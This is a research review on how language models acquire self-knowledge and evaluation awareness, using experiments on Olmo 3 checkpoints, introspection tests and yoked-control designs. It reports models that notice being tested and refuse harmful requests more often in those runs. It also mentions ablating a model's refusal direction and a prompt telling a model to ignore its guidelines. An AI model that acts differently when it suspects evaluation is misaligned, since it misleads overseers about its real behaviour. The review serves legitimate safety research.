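A model has privileged access if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model given the same information can. Of these measures, privileged access is the hardest to explain by what the model has read, because the other model has read the same material. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, doesn't.

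Their main experiment compares Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o:

1. They give Llama short tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and record a property of each answer, such as whether the number is even.
2. They fine-tune Llama to predict the property from a hypothetical question ("Suppose you were asked …").
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o to make the same predictions about Llama, with the same number and mix of examples.
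4. They test both on types of task that neither saw in training, and score them against what Llama actually does.

The models are not allowed to reason in writing before they answer. The questions ask for a property of the answer a model would give, because the model could reproduce that answer itself by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked".

Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Self-prediction was nearly 15 points more accurate on average, and neither GPT-4o's greater general ability nor a difference in how predictable the two models are can explain this. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

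Another result is even harder to attribute to the training data. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not how often it gave other answers. Yet on a task about animal names, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's predictions of its own answer frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7. Training the comparison model on the same data reduced the error only to 21.3.

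The advantage has limits. GPT-3.5 had almost none, at 0.8 points. Models couldn't predict properties of longer answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by running part of the computation that would produce its answer, which would explain why self-prediction works only for short answers.

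These results count against a version of the data-content hypothesis in which a model's knowledge is limited to what its training data contains, but they don't establish the feedback hypothesis. The models learned from a fixed record of their own behaviour, with no reward and no fresh attempts, so some privileged access is possible without a feedback loop. GPT-4o was already a finished chat model before this training, yet it predicted its own behaviour with 32.6% accuracy, roughly what it could have got by always guessing the most common property. Whatever on-policy training OpenAI had given it hadn't produced much of this ability. A test of the feedback hypothesis would have to compare privileged access between models trained on their own answers and models trained on answers from another source.

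### Objections to the evidence for privileged access

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that an advantage like Llama's may come from inherent differences between the two models. Llama's guesses about anything might resemble Llama's answers more than GPT-4o's guesses do, because Llama produces both. The best comparison model would therefore be closely related to Llama, ideally trained from the same starting weights.

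Binder and colleagues provide some evidence against memorisation. They fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this changed how it answered. The new training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

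Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask in *Can LLMs Introspect?* whether a model needs access to its internal states in tests of this sort. They re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text). In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the model reads a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and predicts how strongly its activations favour the correct answer. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to make the same prediction from the input representations of the two names, without access to later layers or the rest of the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, the probe was right 49% of the time, compared with 46% for the model.

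They didn't apply the probe to Binder and colleagues' data, and they accept that the self-prediction result meets the requirement of privileged access. They object that a model could simulate its own answer without representing its internal states *as* its own, and they raise a similar objection to experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. This may well be right about introspection in the philosopher's sense, but an experiment on the feedback hypothesis needs only an outcome that the text couldn't have supplied, and it should include an input-only probe to check that.

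*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Someone who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone could read it.

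Song and colleagues applied this to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. They had four models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same prompt and sentence.

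That is a clear failure, but temperature is unusually hard to introspect on. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so it affects the model only through the sampled tokens the model later reads back. The result is a good reason to require a comparison with other models, but it doesn't show that models lack privileged access to things they compute themselves.

### Removing what models have in common

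In the most extensive challenge, Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model configurations from six companies on nine behavioural evaluations. To evaluate sycophancy, for instance, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and computed the correlation r between its predictions and its behaviour.

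When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models predicted their own behaviour very badly (r = 0.04). When the models also saw the exact test questions, r rose to 0.24. But when they saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", r was 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour even better (r = 0.35). If a model's answers were about itself, they should fit its own behaviour best, but they fitted other models' behaviour almost as well (r = 0.25, compared with 0.27 for its own). Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 weren't detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

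To isolate anything specific to one model, the study used a partial correlation, which measures whether a model's predictions still track its behaviour after controlling for the average behaviour of the other models. For models that had seen the questions, this correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20. It may reflect a little self-knowledge, or a model may have interpreted the questions well in a way that the others happened not to share.

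These findings can be reconciled with Binder and colleagues' because the two involve different kinds of self-knowledge. To predict whether its next number will be even, a model could partly run the computation that produces the number. How often it gives in to users is a pattern across many conversations, which no single computation contains. Feedback would have the most to add to knowledge of such patterns (e.g. "I usually get this kind of problem wrong"), so an experiment should measure both kinds. It should also use tasks on which models have distinct strengths and weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in how well a model does on different exam subjects is specific to that model, compared with up to about 97% on tests of whether agents follow company policies. A study that asked models to predict their exam results would therefore have almost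 no model-specific variation to detect.

An experiment that compares scores before and after training can use plain subtraction instead. Take an invented case. Before on-policy training, model A predicts its own answers with 40% accuracy, and afterwards with 52%, a rise of 12 points. Three other models have read the same text as A but never trained on their own outputs. They try to predict A's answers too, before and after A's training, and their average goes from 35% to 44%, a rise of 9. Then

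self-specific gain = (52 − 40) − (44 − 35) = 3 points

The 9 points may have come from reading about AI assistants, or because A became more predictable to everyone. Only the remaining 3 could be an effect of feedback, and they would be easy to mistake for noise. If each of the four figures came from 1,000 separate questions, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 3.1 points, as large as the effect. With 10,000 questions per figure, it would be about 1 point.

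The subtraction works only if every model is predicting A's current behaviour, which training can change. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, that behaviour changed, so the models' predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Geiping had the same problem with out-of-date answers about a model's routing. Researchers should measure A's behaviour again after training and score every prediction against the new record. Binder and colleagues took a similar precaution by training GPT-4o on the behaviour of the already fine-tuned Llama. They also rebalanced the test questions so that guessing the most common answer was no more accurate than before, to check that the GPT-4o retrained on Claude's answers hadn't merely become more repetitive.

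### Acting on the circumstances

Knowledge that never affects behaviour matters less for safety, so an experiment should also measure behaviour. The simplest measure is the difference in how often a model does something, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, between scenarios that look like tests and matched scenarios that look like real use.

A behavioural test isn't automatically better evidence about feedback than a factual question. Text can teach a model that fictional companies and convenient passwords are typical of safety tests, and the model can react to them without knowing anything particular about itself. It can also learn to be cautious around anything odd, so some researchers reverse the incentive and check whether the behaviour changes too. The value of the test depends on what the model must know to act correctly. Any training text could supply the fact needed to follow the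 instruction "Answer in French if you are a language model". To follow "Answer in French if you would get this sum wrong", a model has to know its own limits, and a researcher can compare its success with another model's predictions, as in the tests of privileged access.

### Why verbalised awareness is a weak measure

Many studies rely on verbalised evaluation awareness, in which a model's written reasoning states that it may be in a test. Usually another language model, the judge, reads the reasoning and decides whether such a statement is there. The resulting percentage depends on at least four quantities:

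v = a·s·h + (1 − a·s)·f

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, s is the share of those runs in which it writes this down, h is the share of these statements that the judge catches, and f is the share of runs without such a statement that the judge flags by mistake.

Suppose a model recognises half of its tests both before and after training (a = 0.5), but mentions its suspicion in 20% of those cases before training and 60% after. If the judge flags 90% of responses that mention suspicion (h = 0.9) and 5% of those that don't (f = 0.05), the measured rate rises from 13.5% to 30.5%, although recognition hasn't changed. With a stricter judge (h = 0.6, f = 0.01), the rates would be about 7% and 19%.

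Judges can reasonably disagree, because the statements are often vague. A model might write that a request "seems like a hypothetical", or that the user may be checking whether it will follow the rules. Whether either counts as awareness of a test depends on the judge's instructions, so two studies with different instructions aren't measuring quite the same thing.

Models' willingness to speak also varies, judging by how they answer other questions about themselves. Panickssery and colleagues found GPT-4 extremely reluctant to claim any single text as its own, even texts it had written. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 reasoned that it should say no because claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. Blandfort and Pawar found that models admit to harmful behaviour less when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

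This biases the comparison between an arm trained on model A's own answers and one trained on model B's. If A learns from B's written reasoning, it will probably also pick up B's habit of mentioning tests or keeping quiet about them, so the two arms could differ in s alone. Using the same judge for every arm, without telling it which arm it is reading, would keep h and f roughly constant, and researchers could estimate both from a human-labelled sample. To avoid the bias from s, they also need a measure that doesn't depend on what the model volunteers, such as asking it to choose between "test" and "real use" after each run, or comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use.

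## Evidence from released checkpoints at each training stage

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. Most companies publish only the last one, if any. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from the end of every stage and many from within the stages, along with the data and code that produced them. A researcher can therefore give the same test to the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, see where a score changes, and search the text the model had just learned from. Testing these checkpoints is also far cheaper than training a model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million and took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs.

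Olmo 3 Think learns from its own outputs only during RLVR, so an ability that it already has after SFT or DPO can't require on-policy training. If an ability first appears after RLVR, that doesn't show that on-policy training caused it, because RLVR differs from the earlier stages in other ways too.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey used Olmo 3 to study when a model starts to react differently to its own text. Their five chat models all answered the same 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such entropy gap on the same texts, which suggests that the gap comes from post-training. Across 11 chat models, the gap was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

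The next experiment tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each training stage. Every checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five chat models. The answers appeared as the assistant's reply, as a user's message, or as plain text without chat formatting.

| Checkpoint | As the assistant's reply | As a user's message or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No gap | No gap |
| After SFT | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
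| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with the larger widening |

Other models wrote the answers used for both SFT and DPO. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore infer that a model doesn't need on-policy training to respond differently to its own text. They find this surprising, and suggest that the effect may come from how developers select the data, or from training only on the assistant's side of the conversation during post-training.

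They also describe a mechanism that could produce the effect without any feedback. Let H be the model's entropy before a token arrives, S the surprise of that token (minus the log of the probability the model gave it), and H′ the entropy afterwards. In Llama, they found that

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

Even in the base model, a token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction, and a less surprising one lowers it. In chat formatting, β is also strongly negative, so entropy falls even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. If β were −0.2, a token with S = H = 0.5 nats would lower entropy to 0.4. If SFT makes a model more confident whenever it writes as the assistant, its own replies will consist mostly of unsurprising tokens, each of which makes it more confident about the next. Another model's reply repeatedly interrupts this process with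 words that the model reading it wouldn't have produced.

If this is right, the gap is largely a response to familiar text, which is the perplexity objection again. Another of their experiments supports this reading. When Llama read text it had written in one persona while prompted to adopt another, its entropy was higher than when the personas matched, although Llama wrote the text in both cases.

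Familiarity could explain the SFT result in another way. SFT taught Olmo to imitate models such as DeepSeek-R1, and none of the five comparison models had written the SFT answers, so Olmo's own replies may have resembled its training data more closely than the comparison models' replies did. Giving the SFT checkpoint new answers by DeepSeek-R1 would test this. If its entropy were as low on those as on its own answers, the gap would be due to familiar style rather than authorship.

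The widening at RLVR is weaker evidence than the rest. Each checkpoint read its own answers, so the texts changed from stage to stage. RLVR may have made Olmo's prose more predictable to any model, and the stage comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include other models reading Olmo's answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open the possibility that on-policy reinforcement learning produces a different kind of recognition from the one they measured. They asked simple questions and tested no agents. An agent's own text alternates with error messages, search results and files, and an agent would learn the most from a feedback loop in that setting.

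### Noticing a prefilled answer

A developer can write the opening words of a model's reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B Instruct there was a 50% chance that researchers had prefilled its reply, and asked it to answer a question and then give a verdict on whether they had. In one trial, the user asked it to think of a food, and the researchers began its answer with "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

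To find out how Llama recognized prefilled answers, Asvin G. and Lindsey edited what it had stored about the question. A language model stores a set of numbers for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. They replaced the numbers for "Think of a food" with those from a prompt asking the model to describe haggis. This made the stored question match the prefilled answer, and the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The same kind of edit could also make Llama disown an answer it had written freely. This worked in all eight areas they tried, though in some only at particular moments. The model apparently compares what it was going to say with what the reply contains.

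This comparison doesn't use the mechanism behind the entropy gap. The edit still worked when applied after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. Applying only the part of the edit that lay along the model's internal representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore acquire the entropy response at one stage of training and the ability to report a prefill at another. Since the prefill experiment used only the finished Llama model, the stage that produces explicit detection is unknown, and the Olmo results can't rule out that on-policy training contributes to it.

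### Mentions of being tested

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* in 2026. In the summary by Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, about 3–6% of runs on safety benchmarks contained reasoning that considered whether this was an evaluation. Those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. (Even if awareness caused the whole difference, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about one point at the top of both ranges, because 0.06 × 18 ≈ 1.1.)

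The rate nearly doubled from Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. According to their documentation, the two models share all their training data, and the only difference is that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

Bharadwaj and Kirk followed the rate through the whole of training. They took 444 harmful requests from five safety benchmarks, ran each one eight times at every checkpoint, and used the same judge instructions as the earlier study. They found the following:

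- **Pretraining:** about 1.2% of the written reasoning mentioned a possible test at the last pretraining checkpoint.
- **SFT:** the rate was high, and declined slightly as SFT went on.
- **DPO:** the rate was much lower at the one checkpoint that the Olmo team released.
- **RLVR:** the rate rose about 1.5 times on average between steps 50 and 2,300. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, it rose 2 to 2.5 times from a low level.

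The pretraining figure is the least reliable of these, because base models have to use a format for written reasoning that they weren't trained on. At the last pretraining checkpoint, 68% of runs followed the format. Commenters noticed that the finished base model, which another graph used as the starting point for SFT, mentioned tests at a rate of about 15%. In an informal check, one of them ran the test on the checkpoints in between and traced most of the jump to the long-context stage, which follows midtraining and teaches the model to handle long documents. If this result holds up, Olmo had begun to mention tests before anyone trained it as an assistant or on its own outputs.

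The rise at SFT has a simple explanation. Bharadwaj and Kirk found 6,735 safety prompts that occur in both the SFT and the DPO data, and ran their judge on the training answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers, which SFT taught Olmo to reproduce, mentioned a possible test in 21% of cases. A model that learns from such answers will pick up the habit, whether or not it recognises anything. This fits the data-content hypothesis, although it's evidence about what the model writes more than about what it knows. (The counts come from the data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, while the checkpoints had 32 billion parameters.)

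### The DPO puzzle and the missing RLVR answers

DPO sharply reduced mentions of a test, although its training data should have increased them. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers in that data mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that mentions fell because the model was still learning from many preferred answers that didn't mention a test, and because 8% is well below the 21% in the SFT data.

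Commenters replied that the absolute rate shouldn't matter, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose that each answer either mentions a test or doesn't, that preferred answers do so with probability p_w and rejected ones with probability p_l, and that the two are independent. Let ρ be the model's own rate before DPO and θ its rate afterwards, and write logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If both answers in a pair mention a test, or neither does, the terms cancel and the pair has no effect on θ. The other pairs contribute the expected loss

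L = −p_w(1 − p_l) log σ(βΔ) − p_l(1 − p_w) log σ(−βΔ)

where Δ = logit(θ) − logit(ρ), σ is the logistic function, and β now stands for the DPO setting that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss is smallest when

logit(θ) = logit(ρ) + (1/β)[logit(p_w) − logit(p_l)]

So θ is higher than ρ whenever p_w is higher than p_l, whatever the initial value of ρ. At the measured rates, only the preferred answer mentions a test in 7.9% of pairs and only the rejected one does in 1.5%, a ratio of more than five to one.

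Real answers have many features besides remarks about tests, and DPO reinforces or discourages them together. If it moved Olmo away from DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning, the remarks could have disappeared along with that style. The effect may also depend on the prompt. A single DPO checkpoint can't show whether the drop was gradual or sudden, and Bharadwaj and Kirk are trying to repeat the stage with checkpoints along the way.

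The rise during RLVR is the most relevant to the feedback hypothesis, because Olmo was then learning from its own answers. The Olmo team didn't release those answers, so nobody can search them as Bharadwaj and Kirk searched the SFT data. The answers and their rewards would allow a direct check of the reward-selection explanation. If answers that mentioned a test had a clearly positive average advantage over the rest of their group, reward was strengthening the habit. An average near zero would make reward a poor explanation. The longer RLVR run behind Olmo 3.1 can't separate the two explanations, because it added more on-policy training and more reward at once. A comparison model would have needed three more weeks of training on answers it didn't write.

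It is also unclear how much of this is awareness of evaluation. Commenters reading the flagged passages found remarks such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which could refer to an ordinary user trying to get around the rules. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a strict judge with a permissive one. On Olmo 3 Think, about 95% of their disagreements came from reasoning about a persona or the task that did not mention evaluation. The permissive judge gave such passages nearly the maximum score. A training stage that changes how much a model talks about its role could therefore change its measured awareness under one judge but not another.

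Bharadwaj and Kirk checked whether models behave differently when they make remarks about tests. They compared runs on the same Fortress question, with and without a remark, because some requests are so blatant that they prompt both remarks and refusals, and comparing all the runs would exaggerate the link. Models refused somewhat more often in the runs with a remark. This difference tended to grow during RLVR, though it varied a great deal between checkpoints.

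### Detecting an injected concept

Stage comparisons become much more informative when researchers also retrain a checkpoint themselves. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, did this for a test in which a model has to notice interference with its own activations. For the concept "bread", they recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added a multiple of the result to the model's activations during a conversation, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The score is

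detection rate with an injection − rate of false alarms without one

A model that says yes at random scores zero.

Macar and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 32B after each stage of its Instruct training. The base model and the SFT version often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. The SFT version scored −11.5 points, which means it claimed to detect a thought more often without an injection than with one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero and the score rose to +9.8. To find out why, they trained copies of the SFT checkpoint in different ways, all on the same 5,000 preference pairs.

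| Training on the 5,000 pairs | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected swapped | −21.8 |

Standard DPO and SFT on the preferred answers differ by almost 28 points, though both start from the same weights and use the same prompts and preferred answers. Exposure to the rejected answers in DPO can't explain the difference, because the shuffled version includes them too. Contrastive training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, produces the ability. The subject of the data hardly mattered. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8, multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, and no single subject was necessary.

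This is hard to reconcile with a strict form of the data-content hypothesis. The same text led to opposite results depending on the training objective, and pairs about mathematics contain little about AI systems. It also gives little support to the feedback hypothesis, because the pairs were fixed and no copy learned from its own new answers. Macar and colleagues varied the objective but not the source of the answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the result would change if Olmo had written them.

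Several results weaken the +14.4 as evidence. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the score was −0.3. The model trained with standard DPO both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 7.0% of trials, compared with 4.6% after SFT on the preferred answers. Much of the improvement in the score came from the model no longer claiming to detect injected thoughts when there were none.

A model's score on the test also depends on its willingness to report what it detects. When Macar and colleagues modified Google's Gemma 3 27B by removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma could evidently detect far more than it had reported. A training stage that taught a model to deny having thoughts would therefore lower its score without removing its ability to detect them.

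The best DPO run on Gemma's base model scored +4.6, whereas Google's finished version scored +38.2. Macar and colleagues attribute the gap to further training stages or data that they couldn't reproduce. On-policy reinforcement learning might explain the gap, but better preference data alone could also be enough.

### When a model starts to speak as an AI

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examined an earlier part of self-location, whether "I" in a model's output refers to an AI at all. Šekrst gave the same forty items to two small families of models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on newer web text that includes them. If models pick up their identity by reading about chatbots, OLMo 2 should have begun to speak as one during pretraining, and Šekrst expected that it would.

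The base models rarely used first-person AI language. It appeared in only 0.15% of the continuations by the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and on inspection all of these cases were accidental. The rate for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was 1.8% at the end of pretraining. Across the OLMo 2 base checkpoints, 74% of such language came from prompts asking for a story about a chatbot, so the model had learned to write about machines that describe themselves but didn't write as one by default.

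After SFT the rate was 31.1%. The training text changed just as abruptly. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, the newer web collection. In the SFT data it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. (Dolma v1.7 is a stand-in for OLMo 2's exact pretraining data, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.)

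The rate hardly changed in later stages, at 33.5% after DPO and 33.8% in the finished model, after RLVR. With 1,250 continuations per stage, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so RLVR, the on-policy stage, had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need on-policy training to call itself an AI. It also narrows the data-content hypothesis, because web descriptions of chatbots weren't enough for a model of this size, and the decisive text was that in which the assistant itself speaks as an AI.

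Even after post-training, the identity depended on the chat format. When Šekrst gave the post-trained models the same prompts without the markers that show whose turn it is, the rate fell to between 5% and 7%. Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment found a similar dependence in Olmo 3 after SFT, whose entropy was lower on its own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn.

A model can also speak as an AI without having consistent knowledge that it is one. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the finished OLMo 2 described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and birdsong. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. A frontier model may well be more consistent, since Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and much less post-training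 than frontier models have.

### What changes between one stage and the next

The three outcomes measured on Olmo 3 models don't all change in the same direction. DPO extended the entropy gap and made injected concepts detectable, but reduced remarks about tests. This counts against the idea that each stage simply adds some situational awareness. A more serious problem is that each new stage changes several things at once, as the training of Olmo 3 Think shows.

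| | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO | DPO to RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | From web writers and mixed sources to other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | To Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | To Olmo itself |
| Content | From general text to assistant answers, 21% of which mention a test on shared safety prompts | 8% of preferred and 1.6% of rejected answers mention a test | Unknown, because the answers are unpublished |
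| Objective | From predicting all text to reproducing answers | To favouring one answer over another | To earning reward |
| Earlier training | Pretraining only | Pretraining and SFT | Pretraining, SFT and DPO |

A stage comparison gives one number for each column, such as the rise of about 1.5 times during RLVR, but four or more changes could account for it. More checkpoints don't help identify which one did. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of whether training makes models seek power and resources, tests 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring. This rules out differences between test items as an explanation, and the 14 RLVR checkpoints show when a change happens within the stage. But author, objective and reward are the same at all 14, so their effects can't be separated.

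RLVR may only bring back a habit that DPO had suppressed, because it starts from a model that has already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to remark on tests. Olmo 3 RL-Zero would be a better model to study because it skips SFT and DPO, but none of these four studies tested it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* does include an RL-Zero model trained on code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy in recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe that read the same information from its activations showed no clear trend. A change in a model's output during reinforcement learning therefore needn't reflect a change in what it represents, and the same could be true of remarks about tests.

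The order of the training stages can show that Olmo itself didn't need on-policy training to acquire the habit of remarking on tests, but not that the habit would exist if no model had ever trained on its own outputs. DeepSeek-R1 had already been through reinforcement learning on its own outputs when it wrote the answers used in Olmo's SFT. If that training gave DeepSeek-R1 the habit, then SFT passed a result of on-policy training on to Olmo.

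Separating these causes requires rerunning a stage with one thing changed, as Macar and colleagues did with the objective. The Olmo release makes this possible for the other factors too. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from the Hugging Face account cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of SFT with the original data in the original order to trace when remarks about tests appear. The same code would work with answers written by a different author.

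## Experiments that compare self-generated with other-generated data

In a 1963 psychology experiment, Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. The active animal developed adequate vision and the passive one didn't. The passive animal was a yoked control, which is a learner that receives the data another learner produces and has no influence on it. A test of the feedback hypothesis needs a similar control, a model that receives the same information as one trained on-policy but produced none of it.

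### Tandem reinforcement learning

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the experiment with neural networks that learn to play video games. The paper calls the set-up tandem reinforcement learning, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. Each network estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

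In the basic version, an active and a passive network start from different random weights. The active one plays, and both train on the same batches of its play in the same order. In the forked version, the experimenters train a single network for part of its budget, then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy learns from that play. The copy therefore starts out learning from a player identical to itself.

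Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that were enough for its active partner to learn from. Halfway through training, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In the forked version, the copies started out as skilled as the original but quickly lost that skill in all but the easiest games.

One suspect was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimates as training targets. These networks learn by the update

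Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q̄(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. If the passive network overrates some action, the error gets into its targets and spreads. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's targets, so that both trained on identical situations with identical targets. The passive network no longer overrated actions compared with the active one, yet the gap in performance shrank only a little. In another test, they trained forked copies on the rewards that actually followed each action, with no bootstrapping at all, and the copies still lost their skill. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

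They attribute the passive network's worse performance to a combination of data coverage and function approximation. A good player rarely makes moves it considers bad, so its data contain little about them. A neural network has to extrapolate to those moves from the ones it has seen, and it sometimes overrates one. The active network then plays the overrated move, loses points and corrects its estimate, but the passive network never gets that correction. When the active network made more random moves, the passive one did better relative to it. The gap was also smaller with wider networks, and a passive network that shared all but its last layer with the active one performed just as well.

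When 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

On this account, acting matters because it produces data about the learner's own mistakes. This is a narrower claim than that a learner must cause its experience in order to learn from it. It suggests checking, in any language-model experiment where on-policy training wins, whether the comparison model's data covered the mistakes that the comparison model makes. The forked version also shows that generating the data oneself isn't enough, since the copies got worse while learning from what had been their own play, which wasn't refreshed as they changed. This failure may not carry over to a language model trained to reproduce good answers, because such a model doesn't estimate the value of answers nobody has tried. Game scores also don't measure self-knowledge.

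### Old abilities lost in training

Most language-model experiments that compare self-generated with other-generated data measure catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on a new task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, wanted to know why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. The two methods differ in where the answers come from, but reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't. They therefore trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods that separate these differences:

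| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushed away from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed external set | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO scores each answer against others to the same question, 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers, and SimPO is a relative of DPO. How well the model kept its old abilities depended on where the answers came from. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, preserved old abilities better, while SimPO behaved much like SFT.

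The proposed reason is that a model's own correct answers ask less of it. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer in wording A with probability 0.3, and the same answer in wording B with probability 0.1. If the developer keeps only its correct answers, the training data contain A and B in the ratio 3 to 1. If the data come from another author who always uses wording B, the model has to abandon A as well. The distance between the new distribution q and the old one p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

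KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

which is about 0.92 nats for the model's own filtered answers and 2.30 for the other author's. Both sets of data are entirely correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers always gives the closest distribution, in this sense, among those that contain only correct answers.

A similar divergence, taken in the other direction, predicted how much the models forgot. It explained 96% of the variance in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the researchers could also calculate the set of correct labels that would change the network least. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although the network hadn't produced them. Ordinary SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

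On-policy training seems to reduce forgetting because of the data it selects, and other data with the same properties work as well. This is close to the data-content hypothesis about situational awareness, though "content" here has to include wording and how often each answer occurs.

### Authorship without refresh

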